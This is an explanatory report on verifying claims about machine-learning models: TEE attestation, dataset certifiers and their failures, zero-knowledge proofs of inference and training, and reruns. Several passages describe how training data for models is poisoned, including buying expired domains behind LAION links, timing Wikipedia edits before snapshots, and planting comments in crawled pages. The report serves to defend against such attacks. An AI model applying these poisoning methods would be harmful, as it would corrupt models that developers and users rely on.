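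On Azure, Microsoft puts a paravisor, a layer of its own software, inside each confidential VM beneath the customer's operating system. The paravisor manages the virtual TPM that records how the customer's system started, and on TDX machines the launch measurement covers the paravisor itself. Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* reports that Microsoft released the paravisor's source, OpenHCL, when Azure was already using it. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* finds no way to rebuild the running version and no public link between the source and the measurement in a quote. An outsider who finds a flaw in the source therefore cannot tell whether Azure's running version has it. The *Reproducibility* guide still rated OpenHCL as only "source available" in mid-2026.

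Amazon publishes firmware that outsiders can rebuild and match to the measurements in its attestations, so a large cloud provider can do it. Google's main obstacle seems to be cost. *Transparency has value* says that years of merged changes make some of Google's code hard to release cleanly, and the forum reply invited customers to tell their sales representatives if closed firmware was stopping them from buying.

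Cloud providers can also change firmware without notice. The same post cites BlackLotus, a 2023 firmware vulnerability that forced machines to restart with a corrected version. After such a fix, a bank that keeps its own list of approved measurements will see one it doesn't know. If it takes the list from Google instead, it may accept new firmware before any outsider has examined it. Accepting only the latest version isn't always safer either. In the post's example, version 1.1 adds a feature and a bug, and version 1.2 fixes the bug. A customer still on 1.0 was never at risk from it, but can know this only if the source is public.

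### Apple's published software

Apple goes further than Google or Microsoft with Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests. According to Converge Digest, a technology news site, each server sends the user's device an attestation whose measurements can be checked against a public log. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect each release, check the log's consistency and run the software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also published the source code of selected components.

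In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google Cloud, using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company will publish all the binaries for that deployment too. It counts everything from firmware to applications as trusted code, including the host's operating system, which confidential computing normally treats as hostile. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

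An outsider can therefore examine much more of Apple's system than of an ordinary VM on Google Cloud or Azure. But researchers have source code for only some components and have to study the rest as machine code. Apple also decides which software its devices accept, so a user relies first on Apple's approval and then on outside researchers to find what Apple missed.

Outside researchers do find flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in Private Cloud Compute that let a file path lead outside its intended folder. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that the flaw allowed an attacker to write files with full administrator rights and redirect the service's usage data. An attestation could not have warned users, because the flaw was in software that Apple had approved.

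## What does a dataset certifier vouch for, and how can it fail?

An approved measuring program on sound hardware gives the right figure for whatever file it reads, but it can't check whether the data in the file is true. The credit-scoring company could easily exploit this by inventing 10,000 loan applicants, running its model on each of them, and saving the model's own answers as the correct ones. The accuracy program would then report a score of 100%, which would be the right figure for that file. Intel's signature would be genuine, and the program's measurement would be on the bank's list.

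Training data is just as easy to fake. If the company has 100,000 real records and only 20,000 are about women, it can change the sex field in 30,000 of the men's records. The distribution program will count 50,000 records marked "female" and attest that the dataset is balanced. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a design for proving cryptographically how a provider trained a model, calls such verification "hollow without credible claims about the data".

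### Properties that a program can and cannot compute

Duddu and colleagues distinguish computational properties, which a program can work out from the model and data, from non-computational ones, which depend on facts that the model and data don't contain. Their examples of non-computational properties are provenance (where the data came from) and suitability for a particular use. Many claims about a dataset are partly computable.

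| Claim | What a program can compute | What somebody has to vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | The share of records marked "female" | The people exist and the marks are right |
| Accuracy | The share of answers that match the file's labels | The labels are true |
| Licence | Which licence the metadata names | Whoever chose the licence had the right to grant it |
| Consent | How many records have a consent field | The people agreed and knew what they were agreeing to |
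| Source | Whether a signature on the data is valid | The signer collected the data as claimed |
| Fitness for lending decisions | How the records compare with, say, national income figures | This comparison is the right one for lending |
| Overlap with another dataset | The number of identical records | Nothing further |

A program can check more of a company's claim about a dataset if the company gets the data signed earlier, by its supplier. If a credit bureau signed every record it supplied, a program in the TEE could check the signatures and attest that all the records came from the bureau. The bank would still depend on a certifier, but the certifier would be the bureau, which would know how the records were produced.

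A certifier is still needed when cryptography replaces the TEE. *ZKPROV* (2025) lets a user check in zero knowledge that a language model's answer is linked to an authorised training dataset. The design assumes that an authority, such as a health-care institution, owns and authenticates the datasets.

Some datasets need no certificate of their own because a program derives them from a certified one. To attest a model's robustness, Laminator makes small changes to test records inside the enclave, designed to fool the model, and then tests the model on the altered records. The quote shows how the enclave made the new set, so the new set's hash can take the place of a certificate. The original test set still needs a certifier's signature.

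### What a certifier can sign

A certifier signs a dataset's hash along with a statement that might describe the data in detail, such as "a random sample of 2024 loan applicants, labelled by whether they repaid". Duddu and colleagues also allow for certifiers that only name the dataset, such as the standard Census income test set. The bank then has to find out for itself whether that dataset is any good.

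A certifier can check a public test set fairly easily because it can download the file. The company's training records are confidential, so the company would have to show them to the certifier or let it examine how the company collects them. Laminator keeps the data from the verifier, but some other outsider probably still has to see it before anyone can vouch for non-computational claims about it.

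A certifier can also compute a property itself and sign the result, as Hugging Face does for some test scores. The bank then doesn't need a quote or have to trust a chip manufacturer for that figure. In Hugging Face's *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, a bot adds a token to a model's results to show that the company's automatic evaluator produced them. The current system, which Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes as a work in progress, gives a score a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a toolkit called Inspect AI. Anyone can propose a score without a token, and it appears with a "community" badge while the proposal is open.

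Such a certifier needs access to the model or data, and it can certify only what its own software computes. If Hugging Face offered no test of fairness in lending, the company couldn't get a verified fairness score there.

A verified score can also leave out which version of the test set was used. Hugging Face's format requires the name of the benchmark, but the hash that identifies the dataset's revision is optional. Without the hash, a reader can't tell whether a score dates from before or after the maintainers corrected the questions.

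Apart from services like this, dataset certifiers are still mostly hypothetical. Duddu and colleagues name CIFAR and Hugging Face as possible certifiers, and Duddu lists trusted certifiers among the assumptions in his talk, but neither points to a signed certificate that a verifier could use today. No organisation seems to issue such certificates for this purpose. Evidence of how certifiers might fail therefore comes mainly from datasets that people trusted without a certificate.

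### Wrong labels in test sets

An honest certifier can sign a test set that contains wrong answers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, based on an algorithm that flagged suspicious labels and people who checked them.

An error rate of this size can matter when a rule sets a minimum score. If 3.3% of the labels in the Census test set were wrong, a correct answer from the model would count as a mistake whenever the label was wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, a mistaken answer would count as correct. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes,

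attested accuracy = 0.967 × true accuracy + 0.033 × (1 − true accuracy)

An attested accuracy of 81.09% would then mean a true accuracy of about 83.3%. If the legal minimum were 82%, the company would fail because of errors in the test. Label errors can also raise a score, for instance if the model has learned the same errors from its training data. Comparisons between models seem safer, since the 2021 study found that removing or correcting the bad labels left the rankings unchanged.

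Some recent audits have found much higher error rates. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit of MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. The audit flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors. In one, GPT-4 may have confused haemoglobin with albumin while extracting values for the answer key. In another, the code for a coma score counted a value twice. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports substantial errors in every public structured-output benchmark its researchers reviewed. These benchmarks require a model to return data in a fixed format.

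Physics tests had a similar problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 152 cases from three public test sets. The auditors blamed the benchmark or its grading software in 148 cases and the model in four. On a set of expert-written physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79% after the audit. Part of the increase may come from dropping questions, because the corrected scores cover only the ones the auditors kept. Many of the faults were in grading software, which is the responsibility of whoever approves the measuring program. Still, a company could have obtained a valid quote for the 47%, and a certifier could have truthfully signed that the questions were the standard ones.

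Errors also spread between datasets. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that benchmark labels rarely change after release and that people who build new benchmarks copy them, errors included. Several certifiers could therefore sign different datasets that contain the same error. If each had checked only that its file was the published version, their agreement would be little evidence that the labels are correct.

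### Wrong licences and sources

Licence records are often missing or wrong. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the origins of 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections used to fine-tune language models. More than 70% of licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the licences checked on Hugging Face, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author intended, often a more permissive one.

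A certifier could correct many of these records, but the work is slow. For each dataset, Mahari and colleagues searched the paper, the code repository and the hosting pages for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. This reduced the share of unspecified licences from over 72% to 30%. They do not present the results as legal advice because they had to rely on what the creators reported, and a creator who took the data from elsewhere may have had no right to license it.

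Things seem not to have improved much since. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face declared their training data. Among the datasets in its main audit, 2.3% came with both the licence text and the required notices, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. The other datasets may still have had the right licence, but a certifier would have little documentation to check a claim against.

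Uploaders supply Hugging Face's licence labels themselves, as *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out. If a certifier copied such a label into a signed certificate, the bank would probably mistake it for the result of an independent check.

### Data that changes after review

Many image datasets are lists of web links with captions, because the images themselves would take up too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user of such a dataset downloads the images from the links. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired domain names from the list and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60.

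In a local simulation, the researchers replaced a much smaller share of the dataset, 1,000 images or 0.00025%, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. They also bought some expired domains. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although their server returned only error messages. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

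A certificate for the list would not have helped, because the list stays the same when the images behind its links change. LAION-5B, a larger dataset from the same organisation, had a version with hashes, but these covered the text of the links and captions, not the images. A bank that reads a certificate therefore has to ask exactly which bytes the certifier hashed.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets added hashes of the images. These hashes stop the attack if the downloading software checks them. Two older face datasets already had such hashes, but nearly all the download tools ignored them.

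Checking hashes also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring a match would discard two thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

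Storing a full copy has a different weakness, since the copy may preserve a falsehood that was online for only an hour. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot process would reach most articles. An attacker could edit an article just beforehand, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even though moderators would soon undo it on the site. The researchers estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if nothing else, such as a limit on edits, prevented it. They suggest holding each snapshot back for a day and adding the moderators' corrections before release. A certifier should likewise wait before it signs a fresh copy.

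Attackers can also post poisoned text in public comment sections, which requires neither a domain name nor good timing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It concluded that poisoned comments can reach training data, but that only some kinds survive if a developer has a model rewrite the text first.

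Some people are already trying to poison AI training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identified 151 data-poisoning actions, and 64 that used "crawler tarpits" to waste the time of the programs that collect web pages. Participants in the online discussions it studied disagreed about whether the output would get past developers' filters.

A certifier's signature can reveal only changes made after signing. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound-recognition data, proposes a Merkle tree in which each entry covers a recording's identifier, label and file hashes. Changing one label changes the hash at the top of the tree, which invalidates the signature. If someone changed the label before the certifier signed, the signature covers the wrong label, and correcting it would invalidate the signature.

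### Harmful content found late

LAION-5B contains links to more than five billion images, and developers used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to 404 Media, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that the dataset contained 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of which outside bodies had confirmed. LAION took the dataset down. Fortune (2023) reports that until shortly before then, anti-abuse researchers had thought image generators produced such material only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless photos of children.

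LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August, with 2,236 links removed. A certifier who opened 100,000 random links from the original dataset would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of them. LAION found them by comparing the dataset with lists of known links and image hashes from child-protection organisations.

Those lists dated from July 2024 and could not include material that nobody had identified by then. An honest certifier of the cleaned version would therefore name the lists and their date, and not promise that the dataset contained no illegal images. A bank or regulator could then ask for a new check once the lists had grown.

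### Test questions in the training data

A test set can have correct labels, a proper licence and a valid certificate and still give a misleading score, because the model may have trained on the questions. If the credit model normally gets 81% of unseen records right but has memorised 5,000 of the 24,421 test records, it will score

(5,000 + 0.81 × 19,421) / 24,421 = 84.9%

The accuracy program has counted correctly, and the hash still matches the certificate. But the bank needs to know the model's accuracy on new applicants, which is still 81%.

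An attested count of the records shared by the training and test sets would catch only exact copies, so the company could get around it by changing a digit in each record. The counting program also needs all the training data, which a company usually doesn't have if it starts from somebody else's model. For example, Chantasantitam and colleagues attested Llama-3.1-8B's score on the MMLU exam questions, which have been public since 2020. Their attestation quote cannot show whether Meta's training data included those questions.

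Errors in a test set can help expose leaks. A model that has learned the subject should disagree with wrong labels, so frequent agreement may mean that it has memorised the test. Land found that one reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with contamination, but also with developers tuning the model too closely to the benchmark. A certifier could plant a few wrong answers to check for leaks and leave them out of the score.

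Proof that the company did not train on the test set would be better. Systems that check training data can usually show only that certain data was used. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method that can also show that certain data was not used, by checking random samples of the training process. If the method proves practical for large models, the company could add its result to the bundle. The certifier could instead keep the test questions secret, but the bank would then rely on the hardware to keep them from the company.

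### Stolen keys, fees and withdrawn certificates

Someone could also misuse the certifier's key. The best-known precedent is the 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. An intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that somebody then used to spy on internet users in Iran. The Chrome browser exposed the fraud because it had a built-in list of Google's real keys. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

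Someone who stole a dataset certifier's key could certify the company's invented applicants as the standard Census test set. The bank would notice if it already knew the right hash, but then it would hardly need the certificate. A public log of all certificates would help, because the people who made the real test set could search it for other files certified under the same name. The log would help less with a confidential training set, because nobody outside the company can recognise its hash.

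A certifier may also have reasons to be lenient. If the credit-scoring company pays for the certificate and can choose between several certifiers, a strict one will lose business. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks issued, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A dataset's creators have a conflict too, because they want others to use it. The bank relying on the certificate could reduce the problem by choosing the certifier itself, or a regulator could assign one and collect the fee.

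Even a good certifier will sometimes need to withdraw a certificate. Duddu and colleagues describe no way to do this for datasets, whereas Intel publishes lists of revoked keys. If a certifier had signed LAION-5B in 2022, its signature would still pass a check today. The corrected dataset has a different hash, so a new certificate for it would not cancel the old one. An expiry date or a list of withdrawn certificates would limit the damage, provided the bank got the list from the certifier and not from the company.

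The consequences of a withdrawal depend on what the company used the dataset for. If the test set had wrong labels, the company can repeat the accuracy test on the corrected version, but it may have to train the model again if the problem is in the training data. The certifier should therefore give its reason, so the bank knows which results to reject.

### Connecting the certificate to the training data

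The hash in the certificate often differs from the one in the proof of training, because the company has preprocessed the data or used a multiset hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for example, turned the text of BookCorpus into tokens for GPT-2 and joined them into sequences of 1,024.

PAL\*M's binding and preprocessing attestations close these gaps. Let D be the certified dataset, D_pre the processed version, h an ordinary hash and MSH a multiset hash. The bar joins two values end to end.

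| Attestation | Hashes in the quote | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement binding | h(h(D) \| MSH(D)) | Both hashes belong to the same dataset |
| Proof of preprocessing, data on disk | MSH(D), MSH(D_pre) | The approved program turned D into D_pre |

The bank can follow the chain without seeing any records:

1. It takes h(D) from the certificate and checks the certifier's signature.
2. It gets MSH(D) from the company, joins it to h(D), hashes the result and compares it with the binding quote.
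3. It finds the same MSH(D) in the preprocessing quote, next to MSH(D_pre).
4. It finds MSH(D_pre) in the proof of training, next to the hash of the model.

If the original dataset fits in protected memory, the preprocessing quote contains h(D) itself, and the company can skip the slow binding step. On one hundredth of BookCorpus, attesting the preprocessing in memory added one second to a job of nearly four minutes.

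Whoever approves the binding program should check that it computes both hashes from the same bytes. Otherwise the host could swap the data between two reads, and the binding quote would link the certificate to a dataset the certifier never saw.

The preprocessing program also needs careful review. PAL\*M's attestation for training includes a hash of the settings, but its attestation for preprocessing, as defined, does not. The bank will therefore know about a rule for dropping records only if the rule is in the approved code or in the name of the requested operation.

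Matching hashes also do not guarantee that the certifier's statement is still true of the processed data. If the certificate is for a representative sample of applicants and the program drops incomplete records, the remaining records may not be representative, because people with irregular incomes may leave more fields blank. The bank should then ask for a new distribution attestation on D_pre. But a statement about every record, such as that they all came from one credit bureau, remains true when the program drops some of them.

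Neither attestation solves the problem with lists of links. PAL\*M can attest changes that the company makes inside the TEE to a certified file. But if a website has resized an image since the certifier hashed it, the company has no certified copy from which to start the chain of attestations.

### Certifiers and manufacturers compared

The bank relies on both the certifier and the chip manufacturer, but they know different things and fail in different ways.

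| | Chip manufacturer | Dataset certifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The chip, but not the model, the data or the result | The dataset, and also the model if it computes a score itself |
| How outsiders detect a failure | Researchers attack chips that they have bought, but a single forged quote looks genuine | Anyone can check a public dataset, but few people can check a confidential one |
| How far a failure spreads | To every kind of claim attested on the affected chips | To claims that use the dataset, or to all of the certifier's datasets if its key leaks |
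| Who is liable | Unclear, and Intel and AMD promise no protection against attacks on the memory bus | Unclear, and likely to depend on the certificate's wording and any contract |
| How easily a verifier can replace it | With difficulty, because there are few manufacturers and the prover needs new machines | Easily for public data, but not if only one body knows how the data came about |

A bad certificate for a public test set is easier to recover from than a stolen Intel key, because another certifier can examine the same file without the company buying new hardware.

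When training data is confidential, the certifier may be harder to check than the hardware manufacturer, because researchers can buy and test an Intel server but can't buy the company's customer records. If the certifier accepted the 30,000 altered records as real, the mistake might be discovered only if an employee reported it or someone compared the file with the original loan applications.

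## Can the verifier depend on fewer or different parties?

To accept the credit-scoring company's claim, the bank relies on Intel, on whoever houses the server, and on certifiers for the measuring programs and the test set. It could try to do without one of them, or consult two of the same kind and accept the claim only if they agree. Every option requires more computing time, more money or less secrecy, and nearly all add another party the bank must rely on.

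### Proofs instead of hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince a verifier that a calculation produced the claimed result without revealing the private inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, which fixes the weights much as a hash would. It then writes the calculation as equations in modular arithmetic and encodes the intermediate values as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, so a single wrong value makes the provider's polynomial differ from the correct one almost everywhere. The verifier therefore tests the equations at a random point. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) draws such points from a number system with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so a wrong polynomial passes one test with probability at most d/2¹²⁴. To keep the weights secret, the provider masks the values it reveals with random numbers.

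The verifier no longer has to trust the manufacturer or the operator, because a proof is equally convincing whichever machine produced it. The verifier must still trust the certifiers, because a proof of accuracy on invented applicants is as valid as one on real applicants. Someone also has to confirm that the equations express the right fairness formula, just as someone had to approve the measuring program.

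The bank also depends on the people who wrote the proof software. Some proof systems start from a secret number that their creators must destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Proof systems built on hashes don't need such a secret.

Duddu and colleagues chose TEEs for Laminator because they judged proofs too slow and too hard to adapt to new properties. They cited a 2023 result by Garg and colleagues for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. With 262,144 records of 1,024 attributes each, training and proving together took 72 seconds per epoch, or pass over the data.

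Proofs now work for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic staff built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100, but it works on 24 requests at a time, so a customer would wait nearly four minutes for a proof.

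The table compares FlashProve with other recent systems. The figures for zkLLM and VeriLoRA come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). VeriLoRA proves LoRA fine-tuning, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it changes only small add-on matrices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs. The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

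| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 s |
| Sable | A whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s, or 41 to 50 times the normal computation |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 s, or 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s, or about 1,000 times the step itself |
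| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | Size not stated | 16.8 to 31.2 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 s for the operations covered |

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. Checking an 18.78 MB FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

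A provider could reduce the computing needed for proofs by proving only a random sample of its answers. If each proof takes 72 times the normal GPU time, proving 1% of answers adds 72% to the provider's computing, and proving one in a thousand adds about 7%. The provider must not know which answers the verifier will pick until it has sent those answers. If it used a cheaper model for 100,000 of a million answers, checking one in a thousand would probably catch about 100 of them.

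### What the proofs leave open

Most of these systems produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Providers run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, while the proofs need exact whole numbers. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's converted version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's version of Maverick does so at 6.8% to 9.4%, depending on the text. A provider can serve the converted model to everyone and accept some loss of quality, but a proof about the converted model is little evidence about a service that runs the original.

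*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by checking random pieces of the floating-point computation and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the tolerated share of skipped computation from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

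*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even faster method. The provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals only those on one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. But the check covers only that path, and the proof contains some of the model's weights. Sable would also leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

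The software can have bugs too. The FlashProve team wrote machine-checked proofs of its protocol's security, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code agree. The verifier here gets its checking program from a company that also sells models, but because the code is open, a customer can have someone else review it or write another checker.

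A proof for the credit-scoring model takes little computing time. Xia and colleagues list a proof of one GPT-2 run, apparently for 32 tokens, that took 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server processor. Such a run needs around 4 billion multiplications, and testing the larger Census model on all 24,421 test records needs about 7.5 billion. If proving time scales with the number of multiplications, the company could prove its 81.09% result in about 40 seconds. It would need software adapted to its model, but the bank would then not have to trust Intel for this figure.

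### Proving how a model was trained

Training is harder to prove because each step also computes how to change the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving even one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2.9 TB of memory allocations in total, so the prover has to work through the layers one at a time. If proving takes 1,000 times as long as the computation itself, an hour of fine-tuning would take about six weeks to prove. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* would need 47 to 87 hours to prove 10,000 steps, and a laptop could then check the combined proof in 132 milliseconds.

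Liang and colleagues skip the training run and prove its result:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as accuracy or the gap between two groups.
2. The provider commits to the finished model.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test data.
4. The provider proves the model's score on those data.

This order prevents the company from tuning the model to the test set or picking the best of fifty models after seeing the results, both of which it could do with an attested score on a fixed test set. The auditor must still choose questions that nobody has published. The proof also shows nothing about the training data, so a regulator couldn't use it to check whether a third of the records were about women.

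*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check the training of the largest models. The provider commits in advance to its data, starting weights and architecture, and publishes hashes of intermediate values while it trains. An auditor later picks steps at random, and the provider proves that it computed them correctly. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the proofs themselves. An earlier estimate for proving training put the overhead at a factor of about 500,000. The new figures are projections for a system that nobody has built. The researchers list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable prototype to take about three years.

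Even this design relies on more than mathematics. A provider could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place on its machines, so the auditor installs a recorder on the network cables between them, and somebody has to guard the recorder. The proposal also includes a cheaper version that uses a network card with signed firmware, but this makes the verifier depend on a hardware manufacturer again.

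### Quotes from two manufacturers

The bank could keep using TEEs and depend less on any one manufacturer. The company would run the accuracy program on an Intel machine and again on an AMD machine. The bank would accept the score only if both quotes contained the same hashes of the model and test set and the same result. This adds AMD to the parties the bank must trust, but neither Intel nor AMD could deceive the bank alone. It also requires a second machine, about twice the computing time, and a second program measurement for the certifier to approve.

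Suppose, purely for illustration, that each manufacturer's attestation fails with probability 0.05. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

But suppose that 0.02 of each 0.05 comes from a cause that affects both manufacturers at once. That leaves about 0.03 for causes of their own, and the probability that both fail is roughly

0.02 + 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.021

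This probability is eight times what it would be if the failures were independent, and more than a third of the probability for a single manufacturer. A third manufacturer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the total could not fall below 0.02.

Several shared causes could make both machines fail. Attacks with memory interposers have succeeded against both Intel's and AMD's machines. If the company keeps both servers in its own building, it can tamper with both, so the bank should ask for machines at two unconnected operators, each with its own custody endorsement. Intel and AMD are also subject to the same government. If both machines run the same faulty fairness script, they will produce the same wrong figure.

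An Intel quote combined with an Nvidia one, as in PAL\*M, doesn't provide this kind of protection. Each chip does a different part of the job, so the claim can fail if either chip does. With the same illustrative numbers and independent failures, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

which is almost twice the risk of relying on one manufacturer. In practice, a stolen Intel key was enough to get around Nvidia's attestation too.

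### A second certifier

Another certifier's opinion is useful if it rests on different evidence. In the earlier example, the company had changed the sex field in 30,000 men's records, so 60% of the 50,000 records marked "female" were false. Any number of certifiers could read that file and find 50,000 women. Another certifier might instead take five of those records at random and compare them with the original loan applications, held by a credit bureau. The probability that all five happen to be genuine is

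0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

so this small check would expose the fraud 99 times out of 100.

Two certifiers are not independent if both rely on the same records, copy the same published labels, or need the company's fees. The bank should therefore ask each certifier where it got its information, not just compare their conclusions.

Two reviewers who read the same measuring script may overlook the same mistake. It is better if one of them writes a new script from the formula and compares the results. Even then, they may make some of the same errors. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. A public log of approved measurements lets more outsiders inspect them.

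The bank must also require all the certifiers to agree. If it accepts a certificate from any one of three, the company can choose the most careless certifier. If each certifier independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of the three fails is 14%.

### Running the job again

A regulator may not need a quote or a proof if it can repeat the work. Training the larger Census model took about 12 seconds, so a regulator with the data, the code and the random starting values could train it again and compare the weights. A match shows that the stated data and settings produce the model. The bank then relies on whoever repeats the work instead of the chip maker's key or the company's machine. It still needs the dataset certifier, because false records give the same model both times.

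The company must share its model and data with whoever does this. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have the weights, the hidden instructions or the random numbers behind an answer. A regulator with inspection powers can often obtain them.

The same program can also give different results on different machines. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a sum among thousands of small units, and the order of additions can change from run to run. In a language model, such a difference may change one word and therefore every word after it.

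Developers can force operations to run in a fixed order. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The overhead is much larger when several processors share the work within each layer, because fixing the order of their communication reduces bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

For sampled answers, the verifier can tolerate small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) computes a hash from the model's intermediate values that changes little when the values change little. A verifier that has the model runs the same input and compares the hashes to check whether the provider altered the model. This takes little computation but gives only statistical evidence, and it might miss a change that resembles rounding error.

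An auditor can also rerun part of a training job. Suppose the company saved its model at 10,000 points and the auditor reruns 300 of the stretches between them, chosen at random. If the company faked 1% of the stretches, the auditor has a 95% chance of rerunning at least one of the faked ones. If the company faked only one stretch, perhaps to add forbidden data, the chance is 3%.

Another method has two or more providers each do the whole job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. For a job with a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and the referee then repeats only the disputed step. The bank has to trust that at least one provider is honest, which Xia and colleagues note is enough, and all the providers see the model.

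### Open hardware

An open hardware project publishes a chip's design, so outsiders can look for mistakes and backdoors. The verifier no longer has to trust the manufacturer about the design, but it still has to trust the factory and whoever certifies the chip's keys.

OpenTitan is a small security chip with a public design. lowRISC, a British non-profit, manages it, with Google among the backers. The chip can check a machine's start-up software and sign evidence about it. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production chips in 2025, so OpenTitan is the closest to ordinary use. It can't protect a running model, because it is a separate chip and not a TEE for large programs.

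AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a similar design that manufacturers build into larger chips. Version 1.0 came out in 2024. Caliptra can make the start of the attestation chain easier to inspect, but the rest of the processor, including the memory encryption that interposers attack, may stay secret.

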